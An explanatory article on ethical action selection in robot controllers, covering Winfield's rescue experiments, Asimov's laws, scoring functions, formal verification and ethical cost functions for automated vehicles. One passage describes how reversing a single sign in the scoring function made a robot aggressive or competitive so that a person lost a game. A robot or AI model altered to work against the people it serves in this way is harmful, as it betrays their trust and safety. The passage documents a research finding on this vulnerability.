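# Ethical action selection in robot controllers: formal specification and tests on real robots

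## Robot controllers, action selection and machine ethics

A robot controller is the program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movement. The robot can usually take any of several actions next, and the controller selects one. A few researchers have built controllers that also use ethical rules to make this choice. Such a controller can reject an action that would hurt someone, or start one that protects a person but doesn't advance the robot's own task.

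Ethical action selection in robots belongs to machine ethics, the study of how computers might reason about right and wrong. Robot ethics, a larger field, concerns the conduct of the people who design and use robots. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, built some of the first robots with ethical action selection. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), Winfield described machine ethics as basic research by a very small community. He knew of no ethical robots in real-world use and expected none for some years.

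The usual argument for putting ethical rules inside the controller is that designers cannot foresee every situation a robot might meet. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out that as machines move into more changeable surroundings, it becomes harder to work out at design time what would be right in each case. The machine then has to make some of these judgements while it runs. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher are computer scientists who specialise in proofs about programs and have worked with Winfield and his Bristol colleagues since the mid-2010s.

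### Three levels of control

Robot controllers vary, but most fit a three-level scheme, which Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) illustrate with a delivery robot in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. The top level generates a long-term goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level breaks that goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom level turns each task into motor actions, such as raising an arm or turning a wrist joint. The levels range from an abstract goal that lasts the whole trip to concrete motor actions that take only a moment.

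Action selection is the step in which the controller picks one candidate action to execute. A candidate action (also called a "behavioural alternative" or "task" in the papers) is anything the robot could do next. The controller makes such choices at every level. The delivery robot may have to choose which of two waiting packages to take, which of two corridors to follow to room 221 and how to reach for the door handle. An ordinary controller would make these choices by criteria such as distance, time or the risk of collision.

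An ethical layer, a separate module that evaluates candidate actions before the robot executes one, can in principle work at any of the three levels. A single motor action, such as turning a wrist joint, is hard to judge ethically on its own. Vanderelst and Winfield address this by having the module simulate the motor actions that a goal or task would lead to, along with their consequences, so that opening a door counts as harmful if the door would hit someone. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) put their ethical layer between the tasks and the motor actions, the level that best suited the rules they had chosen. Each candidate action in their experiments is a place for the robot to walk to.

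### The common scenario: a robot, a person and a dangerous place

Most of the worked examples from the Bristol group and its collaborators use a scene that Winfield (2014) introduced as a thought experiment in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*. A robot is heading toward a hole in the ground, which it can sense. It has four possible next actions: stand still, turn left, go straight ahead or turn right. If it goes straight ahead, it will fall into the hole. If it turns right, it will probably collide with a person who is walking toward the same hole.

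A controller that considers only the robot's own safety has two acceptable actions, standing still and turning left, and the person falls into the hole after either one. If the controller can also predict the person's path, it can choose a collision, which it would normally avoid, to stop the person before they reach the hole. Winfield wrote this behaviour as a single if-then rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the controller outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it outputs the action or actions with the least unsafe outcome for the person.

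In the laboratory version, a patch of floor stands in for the hole and a second robot for the person. This stand-in human (the papers' "H-robot") has no information about the danger and drives straight for it. The robot with the ethical layer is the ethical robot (the papers' "A-robot" or "E-robot"). The term "ethical robot" here does not imply moral agency. The experimenters give the hole's position to the ethical robot's program. The ethical robot has its own destination and must interrupt its trip there to help. The stand-in human has ordinary obstacle avoidance, so the ethical robot can protect it by getting in its way without a collision.

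Winfield, Blum and Liu, in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), ran the scene with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Winfield also describes a variant with two stand-in humans in danger at once. The team deliberately programmed no rule about whom to save, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule. Later experiments used NAO robots, which are small walking humanoids, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. The arena had two destinations, A and B, and the experimenters declared one of them dangerous. Four cameras tracked the robots' positions thirty times a second, and each robot stopped when it came within half a metre of the other. In Vanderelst and Winfield's trials, the stand-in human walked at about 3 centimetres per second and the ethical robot at up to 8, which gave the ethical robot a chance to intercept. The stand-in human could also order the ethical robot aloud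 to go to A or B.

The scene is convenient because it represents harm as a distance, which a camera can measure. It is also a very easy test, because the experimenters programmed the stand-in human to behave much as the ethical robot's program assumes a person will. The program assumes that a person walks in a straight line to one of the known objects, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops when something blocks the way. A real pedestrian might step around the robot and keep walking.

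### Safe robots, built-in limits and explicit rules

A robot that stands still at the edge of the hole is safe, because it injures nobody and comes to no harm itself. Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* outlines a controller designed only for safety. The controller generates the possible next actions, tests each in an internal model, blocks the unsafe ones and leaves the usual action selection to choose among the rest. It would never choose the collision. Winfield, Blum and Liu wanted robots to be "more than just safe", meaning that a robot should sometimes accept a worse outcome for itself to spare a person a much worse one.

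The philosopher James Moor proposed a classification, used by nearly everyone in the field, based on how ethics enters a machine rather than on whether the machine acts safely. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with ethical impact agents, which are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. An example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. Moor's examples are the cockpit device that warns a pilot of approaching ground and the cash machine that checks the account and limits daily withdrawals. A robot that halts whenever someone steps in front of it is also an implicit ethical agent, because its designer considered harm, although the robot itself only reacts.

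Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, they act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. Full ethical agents do this too, but they have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the prime example. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that an explicit agent may only "act as if" it had general principles, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree.

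Winfield claims only that his robot is an explicit ethical agent. Its program simulates the consequences of each possible action and then applies ethical rules to choose between them. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he calls it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot choose how to behave; hard-coded rules for minimising harm compel its decisions. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom he consulted, gave a similarly limited endorsement. She reasoned that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, since most moral theories give some weight to consequences. This is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action all things considered.

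Even the limited claim is open to argument. Moor wrote of sensitive judgements across varied situations, and in 2009 he still thought a sophisticated explicit agent futuristic. One if-then rule in one arena meets the definition only in a minimal sense. Researchers also disagree over whether an explicit agent must be able to justify its choices. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, read Moor as requiring this. In his 2015 article, Winfield reserves this ability for full agents and concedes that his robot could not account for a decision afterwards. Bremner and colleagues later added a log of the robot's reasoning that people can inspect after a run. They too disclaim full moral agency and claim only that the robot's reasoning takes ethical considerations into account.

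Dennis and Fisher argue that if the robot is not a full moral agent, whoever develops or deploys it has a duty to make sure that its reasoning is ethical.

### Asimov's laws as a test code

A developer who takes on that duty needs some rules to start from, and no agreed set exists. Many of these experiments borrow theirs from science fiction. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which go back to his stories of the 1940s, run as follows in paraphrase:

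1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as this conflicts with neither of the other two laws.

Nallur's (2020) survey of the field, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reports general agreement that Asimov's laws of robotics are unsuitable for actual use. Moor observes that the First Law, taken literally, might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, and that a robot assistant might keep interfering with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Bremner and colleagues add that the laws provide no way to resolve a conflict within a single law, as when two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one.

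Bremner and colleagues use Asimov's laws as a "test code of ethics" and assign them no particular status. They chose the laws because these are short and familiar and concern robots and people directly, whereas a general theory such as utilitarianism would first need adapting.

The laws also suit experiments, because their order of priority produces behaviour that observers can check in the arena. Vanderelst and Winfield derived four requirements from this order. The robot should protect itself when nothing else is at stake, enter danger if ordered to, risk itself to protect a person, and disobey an order if obeying would leave a person to come to harm. The First Law's clause about inaction matters most for controller design. A module that can only veto actions could stop the robot from injuring people, but to prevent harm from another source, the robot may have to take an action that its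 ordinary controller did not generate.

### Specification, implementation, verification and validation

Take the second half of the First Law as a rule by itself: do not let a person come to harm. No program can follow it as it stands. A *specification* states what the system must do in terms exact enough to check. Suppose that *d(a)* is the predicted final distance between the person and the dangerous place if the robot takes action *a*. A specification close to the one Bremner and colleagues used would then read: if any candidate action gives a distance of at least 1.5 metres, choose such an action; if none does, choose the action with the largest *d(a)*. (They count anything within 1 metre as danger, and the extra half metre allows for errors in the prediction.)

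In the controller's version of the rule, "harm" means nearness to an object, and "let" means choosing a worse action when a better one is available. The rule applies to predicted distances, not real ones. It treats someone who deliberately approaches the object, knowing the risk, the same as someone who has not seen it.

The *implementation* is the code that simulates each candidate action, measures the distances and compares them, together with the robot that walks to the chosen spot. It may fail to match the specification. Nallur notes that such programs can be fragile, because a small mistake in the code, even a typo that doesn't stop the program from running, could reverse the robot's priorities.

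*Verification* looks for that kind of fault. Dennis and Fisher define it as "establishing that the system under construction conforms to the specified requirements", and formal verification does this by mathematical proof. One widely used method is model checking, which automatically searches all the states of a model to test whether a stated property always holds. The result is written *M* ⊨ *φ*, meaning that the property *φ* holds in every possible execution of the model *M*. For the rule about harm, the checker would give the decision code every possible combination of answers about which action leaves the person safer, and confirm that the code never picks a worse action when a better one is available. The proof does not check whether those answers are correct, so the person can still be hurt if the simulation has misjudged where they are going. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody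 can show that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they argue that a proof can show that it acts for the right reasons.

*Validation* checks whether a system suits its purpose, and for a robot much of this has to be done through real-world tests. Here, researchers repeatedly send a stand-in human towards the dangerous spot and measure how close the stand-in gets to it. These trials can expose a poor prediction, a late decision or a fall, none of which appears in a proof about the decision code, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought to set up. The first e-puck system was supported only by trials of this kind. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) set out to make the ethical part a separate component so that they could verify it as well.

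Validation also has to catch rules that are themselves wrong. Dennis and Fisher found one in a smart-home program that they expected to turn on the lights and evacuate people if a fire broke out in the dark. Lighting used power, so it had a small negative value in the model, and the program's ethical principle forbade using anything negative as a means to a good result. The program therefore ruled out the evacuation. It had applied the principle correctly, but the developers had not foreseen this result.

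No standard test can settle whether a set of rules is the right one. Nallur found no agreed way to validate machine ethics, and reports that most developers test their systems on well-known dilemmas, such as the runaway trolley, on which philosophers disagree.

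## Scoring actions with an ethical desirability function

After simulating several candidate actions, a controller has to rank them. The Bristol group's early robots did this with a desirability function, which converts each action's predicted outcome into a single number, and then executed the action with the best number. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, set two conditions for using such a function in practice. The program must be able to compute an action's desirability from its predicted outcome, which limits the method to ethical rules about consequences. The robot must also be able to predict that outcome in enough detail for the calculation.

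In their home care example, a robot reminds a patient to take medicine, and the patient refuses. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had proposed that the robot should accept the refusal if the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below a set threshold. This rule refers only to consequences, and a health worker or a database could supply the estimates. A ban on lying would fit the method less well, because it concerns what the robot does, regardless of the consequences.

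### The outcome table of 2014

In their 2014 paper, Winfield and colleagues scored the scene with the hole by hand. They gave each of the robot's four actions two danger ratings, one for the robot and one for the person, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A likely fall into the hole rated 10. A low-speed collision rated 4, because it was unsafe but probably low-risk.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
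|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

The if-then rule starts with the person's column, where the numbers are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because these differ, the program ignores the robot's column and outputs the action with the lowest danger to the person, which is the collision. The collision has a danger of 4 for the robot, while standing still has a danger of 0. Winfield points out that the rule closely matches Asimov's First Law, except that the robot sometimes compromises the ban on injuring people to satisfy the clause about inaction.

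Adding the two columns would give the same answer in this case, because the totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10. But if the collision were more serious, rated 6 for each party, its total would be 12, and a robot that minimised the total would stand still or turn left and let the person fall. A robot following the if-then rule would still choose the collision. It would even drive into the hole if that lowered the person's danger from 10 to 9.

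The rule uses only the order of the numbers in the person's column, so the collision could rate 7 instead of 4 without changing the choice. The robot's own safety counts only if every action leaves the person equally safe, and with measured data even two actions will rarely have exactly the same value. The rule also doesn't choose between two actions that tie for the person's best outcome when another action is worse for the person. The program then outputs both, even if one of them would destroy the robot.

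### Potential functions

Hand-written ratings would not work for the e-puck robot because it had many more than four options. The team laid a 6 by 5 grid of points over a 1 by 1 metre area around the hole and the robot's goal, and some of the points lay inside the hole. Driving to each point was a candidate action, and the computer could simulate only about thirty actions before the next decision was due.

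Winfield and colleagues scored actions using potential functions, a standard tool in robot navigation. A potential function gives every point on the floor a value, and the robot moves towards lower values as if rolling downhill. One function drew the robot towards its goal, with values proportional to the distance from the goal. If the simulation predicted danger for another robot, a stronger function drew the ethical robot towards the one in danger; otherwise this second function was zero. The program added the two functions at each grid point to get a basic score. Its ethical logic then factored in the predicted danger to every robot, as the person's column does in the table.

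When the ethical robot was alone in the arena, the hole lay on the straight line to its goal, so the goal function by itself would have driven the robot into it. The program penalised every point whose simulated run ended in the hole, which steered the robot round it.

The rescue function is an odd part of an ethical score, because being near a person in danger helps only by putting the robot in a position to block them. Winfield and colleagues describe the function as not strictly necessary but kept it because it made the robot react much faster. The basic score therefore combines ethical evaluation with navigation, and a high value at a grid point could come from either. Collisions carried no penalty in normal running because the robots' infrared sensors already handled collision avoidance. The potential functions therefore include no counterpart to the danger value of 4 that the table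 gives to bumping into someone.

### The desirability function of 2016

For the NAO robots, Vanderelst and Winfield measured safety directly. Their program predicts where the robot and the person will end up after each candidate action, and takes the distance *d* in metres from each of them to the dangerous place. It then converts each distance into a safety value *q*:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

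This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 0 to near 1. Its midpoint is 0.25 metres, so someone who ends up that far from the danger gets a value of one half. The number 10 sets how steeply the curve rises.

| Final distance from danger | Safety value *q* |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.6 m | 0.97 |
| 1 m | 1.00 |

The program treats a person as out of danger if their value is above 0.75. The value reaches 0.75 at *d* = 0.25 + (ln 3)/10, about 0.36 metres from the dangerous place.

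The total score of an action depends on the person's situation:

- If the person has given no order and the action leaves them out of danger, the total is the robot's value plus the person's value.
- In all other cases, the total is the person's value alone.

Suppose a person is walking towards the dangerous place and has given no order, while the robot is heading to a safe destination on the other side of the arena. If the robot carries on, the person reaches the danger and has a value of 0.08. The robot would be perfectly safe, but its value doesn't count when the person is in danger, so carrying on scores 0.08. If the robot instead steps into the person's path, the person stops 1 metre from the danger and the robot 0.6 metres from it. The person's value is then almost exactly 1 and the robot's is 0.97. Because the person is out of danger, the program adds the two values, which gives a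 score of about 1.97. The robot therefore blocks the person, although this brings it closer to the danger than the person is.

The same calculation applies to self-preservation. If the robot is heading for the dangerous place while the person stands safely elsewhere, continuing scores 1.08 (0.08 + 1). Going to the safe place scores 2.00, so the ethical layer sends the robot there.

All these values describe the end of a simulation in which a person whom nobody blocks walks right up to the dangerous place. In the arena, the stand-in human's own collision detection stopped it half a metre from its goal. At that distance the formula gives 0.92, which counts as out of danger. The robot was therefore responding to a predicted harm that the laboratory set-up would have prevented. This doesn't matter for a demonstration, but in real use such a mismatch would lead the robot to attempt needless rescues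 or miss necessary ones.

### Scoring obedience

Suppose a person standing in a safe place orders the robot to walk to the dangerous one. Because there is an order, the total excludes the robot's own value. The person stays where they are whatever the robot does, so every option has the same score. The ethical layer intervenes only if the scores differ by enough, so the controller carries out the order even though the 2016 function gives no points for obedience.

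If the person walks towards danger after giving the order, continuing with the order scores 0.08 and blocking the person scores about 1, so the layer overrides the order. Once the person has stopped, the layer considers only the two destinations in the arena. The person's predicted position is the same for both, so the scores tie again and the robot can resume carrying out the order.

Without the robot's value, a robot under orders gives the same score to two equally good places to block the person, even if one is 0.3 metres from the danger and the other is 0.6 metres away. Under Asimov's Third Law, it should take the safer one, since neither the person's safety nor the order requires the extra risk.

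In the 2017 journal version, Vanderelst and Winfield added an obedience value to the function, which is 1 if the action carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if there is no order. If the person is out of danger, the score now combines the robot's safety value with this obedience value, and the person's exact distance no longer matters. If the person is in danger, the score is still the person's safety value alone. Whether the robot obeys an order to walk into danger no longer depends on a tie, because disobeying lowers the score by more than staying safe can raise it.

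A conflict between an order and a rescue is harder to work out. If an action follows the order but lets the person reach the danger, its score depends only on the person's safety, so obedience doesn't raise it. The rescue keeps the person out of danger, so its score includes the penalty for disobeying. Whether the rescue scores higher then depends on how the constants in the function balance that penalty against the robot's safety. In the trials, the robot disobeyed and blocked the stand-in human.

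### When a higher score overrides the controller

The ethical layer recalculates its scores about once a second from noisy position data. If it overrode the controller for every small difference in score, the robot could keep changing direction. Both versions of the function therefore have a threshold of 0.2. In the 2016 version, the layer enforces the best option if it scores more than 0.2 above the worst one. In the journal version, the layer enforces the best option if it scores at least 0.2 above the next best.

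The difference matters when there are two good ways to rescue someone. In the example of the person walking towards danger, suppose the robot has a second place to block them, where the person would stop at 1.2 metres and the robot at 0.8. The 2016 function scores the two blocking points 1.97 and 2.00, and carrying on 0.08. The gap between best and worst is 1.92, which is enough to send the robot to the rescue. The gap between best and next best is only 0.03, and the journal version's own function gives the same gap, because only the robot's safety value differs between the two points. Taken literally, the journal version's rule would leave the controller alone and let the person reach the danger, because the two rescues score almost the same.

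The robot intervened in the published trials. The gap may have been wide enough for it to do so if one blocking point was close to the danger, since a robot that stops 0.3 metres from it has a safety value of only 0.62.

Comparing the best option with the worst has the opposite fault, because a single terrible option keeps the gap wide and the layer keeps enforcing whichever option is best at that moment, even if another is almost as good. If noise changes the order of the two blocking points from one second to the next, the robot may walk back and forth between them. Vanderelst and Winfield say they chose the journal version's rule to avoid this kind of unnecessary switching. It might be better to compare the best option with the action already under way. The robot would then leave its own task for a rescue scoring 2.00, but would not abandon a rescue scoring 1.97 to start another.

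### Problems with a single score

Vanderelst and Winfield say that they chose the slope and midpoint of the curve arbitrarily and that other values give qualitatively similar results. That is plausible for their experiments, in which the options lay far apart, but when the options are closer, moving the midpoint can change whether the robot protects the person or itself. Suppose that nobody has given an order, and that one action leaves the person 0.4 metres from the danger and the robot 1 metre away, while another leaves the person 1 metre away and the robot 0.35 metres away. The 2016 function gives the first action 1.82 and the second 1.73, so the robot protects itself. If the midpoint moves from 0.25 to 0.5 metres, the scores become 0.27 and 1.18, and the robot protects the person.

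The cut-off at 0.75 causes this reversal. When no order is in force, it ensures that any action that leaves the person out of danger scores higher than any action that doesn't, because the lowest possible total above the cut-off is 0.83 and the highest below it is 0.75. This sensibly puts the person first, but above the cut-off the program adds the two values, so a gain in safety for the robot can outweigh a smaller loss for the person.

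The score also jumps at the cut-off. If the robot is far from the danger, the total rises from 0.73 to 1.77 when the person's predicted stopping distance from the danger increases from 0.35 to 0.37 metres. A small error in estimating the person's walking speed could easily produce that two-centimetre difference.

Another problem appears when the robot cannot save the person. Suppose the robot has no orders, its own destination is the dangerous place, and the person will get there whatever the robot does. Because every option leaves the person in danger, the function ignores the robot's safety and scores all the options 0.08. The layer doesn't intervene, and the robot walks into danger too, without helping anyone. Both the 2016 function and the journal version give this result. The if-then rule of 2014 handles the case correctly, because when every action has the same outcome for the person,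 it outputs the ones that are safe for the robot. A fixed order of rules in which the robot's safety breaks ties also avoids the problem. None of the four NAO experiments included such a case.

These formulas also cover only one person. With two people in danger, the designer has to decide how to combine their values, and each method amounts to a moral position. Suppose one action saves one person completely but lets the other reach the danger, giving them values of 1 and 0.08. Another action stops both people 0.2 metres from the danger, where each has a value of 0.38. The first action scores higher if the values are added (1.08 against 0.76), but the second scores higher if each action is judged by its worst-off person (0.38 against 0.08).

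Winfield and colleagues encountered this problem with the e-pucks when they put two stand-in humans at equal distances from the hole. The score favoured neither, and in one run the ethical robot tried to save both and reached neither. It saved at least one in about 58 per cent of the 33 runs, but only because slight chance differences in starting position and timing made the program detect danger to one of them first.

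Dennis and Fisher see a more general difficulty. Ethical reasoning usually involves several aims at once, and they argue that the overall aim of human well-being is "not a concept easily captured in a function". They describe both Bristol systems as weighted sums of measurements such as a person's distance from danger and the robot's distance from its goal. In their view, these sums stand in for a more logical kind of reasoning about how bad an outcome is and whether it affects a human or a robot. Some methods optimise several aims without merging them into one total, but Dennis and Fisher expect these to make a robot's decisions harder to understand and verify. They also doubt that simulation can supply all the necessary measurements. It can predict where a person will be, but it is little help in judging whether an action would restrict that person's freedom.

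A compact formula is also easy to turn against the person it was written to protect. If the program put a minus sign in front of the person's value, carrying on would score −0.08 and the rescue about −1, and the robot would let the person walk into danger. Robohub's *the dark side of ethical robots* describes a similar experiment, in which a person playing a game had to choose the correct button. The robot's behaviour depended on a single function *q*. In the ethical version, *q* depended only on the outcome for the person. A competitive version used the outcome for the robot instead, and an aggressive version used the person's outcome with its sign reversed. Under one of the altered versions, the robot did nothing when the person chose the wrong button, and the person lost the game.

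*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) presents this as an inherent limitation of the field. Winfield suggests that perhaps nobody should build ethical robots, because someone could hack them to behave unethically. The argument also applies to robots that follow a list of written rules, since an attacker could reverse those too. Any robot that can work out how to help a person has already done most of the calculation needed to harm them, and with a scoring function, only a very small change is needed to make it do so.

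### Cost functions for automated vehicles

Automated cars already choose their movements with formulas of this kind, although engineers usually write them as costs to minimise. The planner compares possible paths, or sequences of steering and acceleration, and picks the one with the lowest total cost. The cost may include distance from the intended route, passenger discomfort and risk.

Gerdes and Thornton, two engineers at Stanford University, set out how ethical theories could fit into this scheme in a book chapter, *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*. A control problem of the type they discuss has the general form:

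choose the control inputs *u* that minimise *J*(*u*), subject to *g*(*u*) ≤ 0

Here *u* represents the brake, throttle, steering and gear commands, *J* is the cost, and *g* expresses constraints that the solution must respect. The cost corresponds to consequentialist ethics, which judges an action by its results, and the constraints correspond to deontological ethics, which judges an action by whether it follows a duty.

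A car may be stuck behind a broken-down truck on a road with a solid centre line. If crossing the line carries a penalty, the car will cross once the penalty for delay is larger, so the designer has to decide how many minutes of delay justify breaking a traffic rule. A hard constraint against crossing avoids that decision, but the car will wait for as long as the truck is there. The designer must also plan for situations in which no possible movement satisfies every constraint, such as when the car can't stop in time but must still steer.

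Stanford University's *Ethical Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* lists further work from the group, including a paper by Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes on bringing ethical considerations into vehicle control. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) studied how to control the speed of a car approaching a pedestrian who might cross the road. The car cannot observe the pedestrian's intention, so its program keeps an estimate of how likely they are to cross. Thornton modelled this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decisions under such uncertainty, and computed the acceleration or braking with the best expected result for each estimate. She developed two versions through value sensitive design, a method that starts from the values of the people a technology affects. She tested the speed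 control in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), by Geisslinger and colleagues, deals with the distribution of risk among everyone on the road. The planner's cost covers risk, mobility and comfort, and the risk part is a weighted sum of four terms:

*J*(risk) = *w*₁*J*(Bayes) + *w*₂*J*(equality) + *w*₃*J*(maximin) + *w*₄*J*(responsibility)

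The Bayes term rises with the total risk to all road users, and the equality term rises with the differences between their risks. The maximin term depends on the road user who would be worst off. The responsibility term gives less weight to road users who caused the risk themselves. Geisslinger and colleagues use four principles because they think no single principle can distribute risk fairly.

The four principles often conflict, and the weights then determine how much each one counts. For instance, lowering the total risk may mean putting nearly all the remaining risk on one cyclist. The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If no path stays within that limit, or none avoids a collision, the planner switches to a different cost function so that it can still choose a path. Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in simulation.

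*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) makes the choice between the car and other road users explicit. It gives three formulas for the cost of risk at a single moment:

- egoistic: (*w*/*N*) × the sum of *γR*(car)
- altruistic: (*w*/*N*) × the sum of *γR*(other)
- collective: (*w*/2*N*) × the sum of *γ*(*R*(car) + *R*(other))

The sum runs over the *N* other road users. *R*(car) is the risk that a road user poses to the car, and *R*(other) is the risk that the car poses to that road user. The weight *w* sets how much risk matters compared with following the planned route, and the factor *γ* can make later risks count for less.

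An invented example shows how the formulas differ. There is one other road user, *w* and *γ* are both 1, and the car can stay in its lane or swerve.

| Option | Risk to car | Risk to other | Egoistic cost | Altruistic cost | Collective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Swerve | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The egoistic car stays in its lane, and the other two swerve. If the risk to the car from swerving were 0.55 instead of 0.40, the collective cost of swerving would rise to 0.325 and only the altruistic car would swerve.

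Dividing by *N* turns the sum into an average, but the penalty for leaving the planned route stays the same however many people are nearby. If the car endangers one pedestrian on an otherwise empty street, the altruistic formula counts that risk in full. If the planner also includes nine people standing safely on the pavement, the same risk counts for only a tenth as much against the delay of braking. A maximin term like the one Geisslinger and colleagues use would not shrink this way, because it depends only on the person who would come off worst.

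## Ranking actions by rules in a fixed order

When a planner adds up weighted scores, a better score on one criterion can make up for a worse score on another, and the weights determine by how much. Ranking actions by rules in a fixed order doesn't allow this. The program compares the candidate actions on the most important rule and goes on to the next rule only if they tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only for words that share the first. Asimov's laws have this form, and the if-then rule of 2014 partly does.

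### The filtering consequence engine

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield turned the if-then rule into a general procedure. They call their module a consequence engine, because it predicts what each candidate action would lead to before evaluating it. The designer supplies a severity number for each possible outcome and a list of the kinds of actor in order of priority, such as humans first and robots second. The program then does the following:

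1. It simulates every available action and records what happens to each actor, for example that a human falls into the hole.
2. For the first kind of actor on the list, it adds up the severities of each action's outcomes and keeps only the actions with the lowest total.
3. It repeats this for the next kind of actor, using only the actions that are left.
4. When the list is finished, it passes the remaining actions to the robot's ordinary action selection, which picks the one that ends nearest the robot's goal.

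If *S*ₕ(*a*) is the total severity of action *a* for actors of kind *h*, each round of filtering reduces the set of actions *A* to:

{*a* in *A* : *S*ₕ(*a*) ≤ *S*ₕ(*b*) for every *b* in *A*}

Some action always has the lowest total, so the filter never removes every action. A module that vetoed all harmful actions could leave the robot with no action to choose.

The procedure also determines which action to choose when two actions protect the person equally well but one destroys the robot, a case the if-then rule left open. Both actions pass the first round, and the second round removes the one that destroys the robot.

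In each round, the program adds up the severities for everyone of the same kind. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield chose this so that the robot would harm as few people as possible, but it means that harms within a single rank are again weighed against each other. With the severities of the 2014 outcome table, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, the robot will bump into two people (a total of 8) to keep one person out of the hole (10), but it will let that person fall if it would otherwise have to bump into three (12). If a fall counted as 100, the robot would bump into up to 24 people to prevent one. Only the order of the severity numbers matters when each action has one outcome for one person, but their sizes also matter when several people are involved. A designer who chose 4 and 10 to put two outcomes in order may not have meant that a fall is 2.5 times as bad as a collision.

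If two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one, the totals tie. The choice then depends on the robot's own safety and, after that, on the distance to its goal, so the robot may save whoever is closer to where it was already going. The program also lets a designer treat one individual as a separate kind of actor. That settles such ties, but it also means that if a child ranks above an adult, the robot will let the adult fall into the hole to avoid bumping into the child.

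### Comparing measured distances

Actions often have the same severity number but rarely the same measured distance, so if the rules were applied in a fixed order to raw distances, the choice would nearly always depend on the first rule alone.

Bremner and colleagues solved part of this problem with a "good enough" threshold for each measure. They had given up the desirability function because people found it hard to follow how a single number led to a decision, and because arbitrary numbers make model checking difficult. Their program compares candidate actions two at a time, in this order:

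1. how far the person ends up from danger (threshold 1.5 metres);
2. how close the robot gets to its objective, if a person ordered it there (threshold 0.5 metres);
3. how far the robot ends up from danger (threshold 1.5 metres);
4. the robot's walking distance if the person is already close to danger, and otherwise how long the robot would wait at the meeting point before the person arrived.

The first three rules represent Asimov's laws, and the fourth concerns the chance that the rescue works. The robot may fall while walking, so a shorter walk is better in an emergency. If there is more time, a longer wait makes errors in the predicted paths more likely.

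For a distance from danger *v* with threshold *θ*, action *a* is better than action *b* in either of two cases:

- *v*(*a*) is above *θ* and *v*(*b*) is below it; or
- both are below *θ* and *v*(*a*) is larger.

If both distances are above *θ*, the actions tie. For the distance to the objective, where smaller is better, the inequalities run the other way. (The formal definition in the accepted manuscript has the two actions reversed, so that, taken literally, it prefers the more dangerous one. The version here follows the paper's own explanation and the robot's behaviour in the trials.)

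The program could express the same comparison more simply by replacing every distance from danger with min(*v*, *θ*), which caps it at the threshold, and every distance to the objective with max(*v*, *θ*), then comparing the resulting numbers directly. This gives the same result except when a value falls exactly on the threshold.

In an invented example, a person is walking towards the dangerous place A and has ordered the robot to go there too. The robot's three candidate actions are to obey, to block the person's path near A, and to block it further from A.

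| Candidate action | Person's distance from A | Robot's distance from A | Robot's waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | none |
| Block near A | 1.9 m | 1.4 m | 20 s |
| Block further out | 2.3 m | 1.8 m | 5 s |

With distances capped at 1.5 metres, the person's distance is 0.5 metres if the robot goes to A and 1.5 metres if it blocks in either position, so going to A is ruled out and the two ways of blocking tie. The next rule compares the robot's distance from its ordered objective, which is also A. Blocking near A leaves the robot 1.4 metres from it and blocking further out leaves it 1.8 metres away, so the robot blocks near A. The program never compares how much danger each action poses to the robot. Although it overrides the order to go to A, the order still brings the robot closer to the danger than the rescue requires.

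If the person has given no order, the program skips the objective and compares the robot's own danger. The values are 1.4 and 1.5 (after the cut-off), so the robot blocks further out. A robot made this kind of choice in one of Bremner and colleagues' trials. Two of its five candidate actions kept the stand-in human far enough from danger, and it took the one that was safer for itself.

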